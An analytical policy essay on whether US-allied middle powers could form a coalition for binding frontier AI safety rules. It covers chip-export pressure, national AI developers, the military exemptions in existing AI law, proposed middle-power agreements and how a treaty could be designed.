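An ally that relies on American troops usually relies on American technology too. American companies design most of the best AI chips and run the largest cloud services. Washington controls chip exports by licence, so it can put pressure on an ally much faster by restricting chips than by withdrawing a military guarantee. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have given 18 partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. The 18 included seven of the nine, but not Poland or Türkiye. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

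In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. Vice President JD Vance had already told the Paris summit that America "cannot and will not accept" governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, as Computer Weekly reported. Such pressure can work, as when Canada dropped a digital services tax in June 2025, within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it.

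This evidence is stronger than any on military AI, where there is no public record of an ally giving way to an explicit threat. But the tax would have cost American companies money, which none of the AI declarations do. The year after it gave up the tax, Canada signed both the September call and the Paris Call. Dependence on American technology seems to matter most when an ally moves from declarations to enforceable law.

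South Korea's AI Basic Act covers foreign companies and requires the larger ones to appoint a local representative. But its fines are small, and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year.

National AI developers can play the role that arms makers play in the military case. In November 2023, when the EU was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a young company, Mistral, that wanted to compete with the American laboratories, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, argued publicly against strict rules. The timing fits a commercial motive, and France objected to the clause that affected Mistral's product. But the motive is not certain, because France also wanted to attract investment from other companies, and all three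 countries eventually accepted binding rules.

The Paris Call may reflect the same interest. Signatory developers acknowledge the danger of removing a model's safeguards, but add that any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face all signed and depend on such models. Many academic researchers also want those benefits preserved, so the clause is weak evidence of lobbying.

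Governments are also investing in the industry they may have to regulate. Three weeks after the Paris Call, the French presidency announced a European public-private programme for research on "sovereign" AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). A state that has put public money into a national developer will find it harder to accept a rule that slows that developer down.

**Reputation.** Hosting an AI summit offers a government the same rewards as hosting one on military AI, but it evidently does not commit that government to later texts. South Korea hosted both in 2024 but signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. Deference to Washington is a weak explanation, because South Korea did sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. Norway seems to have taken part more out of conviction. Its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had led the break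 from the CCW over cluster munitions. A few days before the September call, he compared AI companies to arms makers, telling the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). However, Norway has no leading AI company, so it would give up little by stepping in.

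The threat from a hostile neighbour explains almost nothing about which countries support AI safety rules. Estonia, Finland and Latvia all signed the September call, although they left the landmine treaty because of Russia. Requiring companies to test their AI models does not take weapons away from these countries' armies.

### Where the comparison fails

A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit the armies of the states that join it, while a treaty on frontier models would mostly limit companies in other countries, because few allies have a developer near the frontier. Allies would therefore give up less by signing a treaty on frontier models, but it would annoy the United States more. Enthusiasm for frontier AI rules is also weaker evidence that a government is willing to restrain itself than support for limits on autonomous weapons.

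Frontier AI is also easier to verify in some ways than autonomous weapons. Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a drone's software will attack without approval, and an army can change the software after they leave. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips that few companies make, so outsiders can at least estimate who is capable of it. Evaluators can also test a finished model directly, which no army would allow with a weapon in service. These advantages shrink once training is over. A company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it with far less hardware than training required.

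AI companies also have a different relationship with the state than arms makers do. Defence ministries buy weapons and license their export, so they can block a product. The Dutch and Australian governments have no such control over OpenAI. But AI companies can make promises of their own, and in Paris they signed the same document as presidents and prime ministers, whereas arms makers do not sign UN resolutions.

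### The military exemptions

Two binding instruments on AI already exist, and both exclude defence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a contractor. So a company that sells a translation system to both hospitals and armies must follow the Act, but one that builds a targeting tool only for an army need not. If a police force later uses that tool for ordinary policing, the Act applies from then on.

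The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to other national security work either, but that work must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The United States, Norway and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

The military exemptions helped make agreement possible. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member, so a law that regulated armies would have faced a legal challenge and probably strong opposition from defence ministries. The convention's drafters wanted American support and got the Biden administration's signature. Neither instrument affects what allied soldiers do together, so neither needed a clause about joint operations.

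The AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses leaves some of the most dangerous uses of AI uncovered. Each government decides for itself what counts as national security, and a company working on a classified project need not report under the Act if a system behaves dangerously. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by describing public international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. But states meeting in Geneva under that framework have so far failed to agree even that they are negotiating. Governments can therefore tell one forum that military AI belongs in the other.

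In practice, ministries do not keep military AI and AI safety so far apart. On 12 November 2026, three days after the Paris Call, Britain and Norway agreed in a single document to explore joint work on AI for their armed forces and to share methods for testing advanced models. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but it brings both subjects before the same ministers. Neither the Paris Call nor the September call mentions military use.

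### Proposals for middle powers

Several researchers have proposed that middle powers make their own arrangements on advanced AI. They disagree about what the coalition is for.

The most far-reaching plan would have middle powers prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, co-author eva b argues that a state that cannot win the race could side with a superpower, but would have to hope that the superpower keeps control of what it builds and that the winner respects the state's sovereignty. Because the state would have little influence over either, eva b concludes that most middle powers have an interest in acting together to deter the race.

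The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, nobody would have to confront a superpower. Afterwards, members would restrict trade with states that crossed agreed red lines, and the pressure would increase as more states joined. Military deterrence would be a last resort.

The population threshold would be harder for these allies to meet than the GDP threshold. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Norway and Türkiye together have around 30% of the world's GDP but only about a tenth of its people. They could not start the agreement without India or several other populous countries, and those countries have their own reasons to want AI and to trade with both superpowers. Washington could also press members one at a time, as it did with Canada over its digital tax. The proposed heavy penalties for members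 that defect might also discourage governments from joining.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, puts the United States and China in charge because it holds that no agreement on AI can work without them. The two would form the initial executive council and check each other's compliance, and states with significant power or leverage over AI might join the council later. Allied middle powers would have influence under this plan mainly if they controlled something those two countries needed.

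Other proposals aim to catch up, or at least avoid dependence. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that "AI bridge powers" pool computing, researchers and data to train competitive models. It counts more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of those researchers work in California, which makes them a less certain asset to their home countries.

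Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is sceptical that middle powers can match the leaders in AI. It cites an estimate that American private investment in AI was $286 billion in 2025, and expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than price.

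Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the rivalry between the United States and China gives US allies bargaining power. Because it is unclear which country would win, Washington needs its allies, and Forethought thinks they should use that bargaining power while it lasts. This plan is the closest to how allies already behave in defence, and it has the same flaw, because an ally that fears abandonment is badly placed to withhold its help.

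All of these plans assume that the countries have some leverage, and the most plausible source is the supply chain for chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies supply many of the necessary materials, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Three of the nine countries could therefore, in theory, slow everyone's progress.

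So far, allied middle powers have used this leverage only in support of Washington. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands both restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China, as the United States had wanted. If they used the leverage against Washington, it could retaliate in kind, because ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including a light source built in San Diego. No government has shown any sign of wanting to try. In their own 2026 texts, the governments ask for tests, reports and an institution, and do not mention trade measures.

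### Designing a coalition

The Review Conference of November 2026 shows the risk of giving every member a veto over the whole process. But a voluntary coalition that outvotes its members too often will lose them. An agreement on frontier AI could follow the compromise in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. States had to consent to join, but a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered, even over a member's objection. Under a similar AI agreement, governments would accept the basic duties by signature. Because capabilities change much faster than diplomats can renegotiate a treaty, a large majority could then update the list of required tests or the level of capability that triggers them.

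The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China never ratified. An AI agreement that required either country's ratification would give that country the same veto. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. But with a low threshold, the first few members carry the burden while their competitors do not. A threshold based on members' economic weight would reassure them more than one based on the number of members.

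If the agreement covers armed forces, allies will ask for a clause like the one that let them join the cluster munitions treaty while still operating with countries outside it. Suppose the agreement forbids the use of models that have not passed certain tests, and an American headquarters uses one to plan a joint operation. An allied officer would need permission to work from the model's output. The drafters could allow that and still forbid the ally to install the model on its own systems. That distinction is harder to apply when both countries share a network, and a broad clause would let an ally use any model the Americans hosted for it. The clause makes sense only if the agreement covers military use and several close military partners would stay out without it.

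On this evidence, a first agreement should probably leave out armed forces, because including them would bring in the arguments that have held up the Geneva talks. The exemption could still be narrower than the two existing ones, covering military uses of a model but not the developer's own conduct. A company would then test a model and report a loss of control whoever the customer was, because such an incident endangers civilians just as much if it starts on a defence contract. States could report classified incidents to one another confidentially, as the Paris Call already allows in general terms.

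Testing is the easiest place for a coalition to begin, because allied governments already have testing bodies, a network and agreed methods. The Paris Call commits its signatories to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. It is vaguer on incidents, where signatories recognise the value of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which commits them to little.

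Useful testing could take the place of decisions, a risk critics also see in the military summits. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what happens when a model fails a test. The Paris Call sets no such limits, which is partly why CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, thought it was too weak, according to Stanciuc. Testers also need access to models, which American companies can withdraw. Making access a condition of selling in the coalition's markets would be firmer than a promise, but it is the kind of rule Vance warned against.

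### Would it bind only those who matter least?

The obvious objection is that none of this reaches the countries where companies build the strongest models. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised it about the September call, which neither the United States nor China had signed. On this view, a coalition of allies would slow its own developers, who are already behind, without reducing the danger. It might even do harm if governments came to believe they had dealt with the problem.

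Middle powers have some influence over foreign AI companies because those companies want access to their markets. The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A global company would find it hard to abandon the combined market of a coalition that added Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea to the EU. Market access works best as leverage over models on sale. It does little about a model that a laboratory trains and uses only internally, where a loss of control could begin, and nothing about a government that runs such a model for itself.

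Supporters can also point out that companies may sign when their government won't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, accepted the Paris Call, which includes a duty to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use. Landmines are a partial precedent, since for years the United States limited its use of them without joining the treaty banning them. But Washington has since lifted those limits, and a company can drop a voluntary promise faster than a government can change its doctrine.

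The most modest reply seems to me the strongest because it does not depend on pressure. If a serious accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing, negotiators would need agreed tests, a definition of an incident and people who had worked together. Middle powers can prepare all of that now. The Geneva expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon could also serve a later treaty.

Even with this reply, most of the objection holds. Preparation does not limit anyone, and the allies have not yet shown that they would go further. Like Belgium's signature on the proposal for a weapons protocol, a call for mandatory testing requires little of a government that has no laboratory to test and has not yet proposed a penalty. An ally would show its intent more clearly if it wrote the tests into its own law, applied them to an American company and kept them after Washington complained. Canada passed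 a digital tax that applied to American companies, but dropped it after Washington complained.
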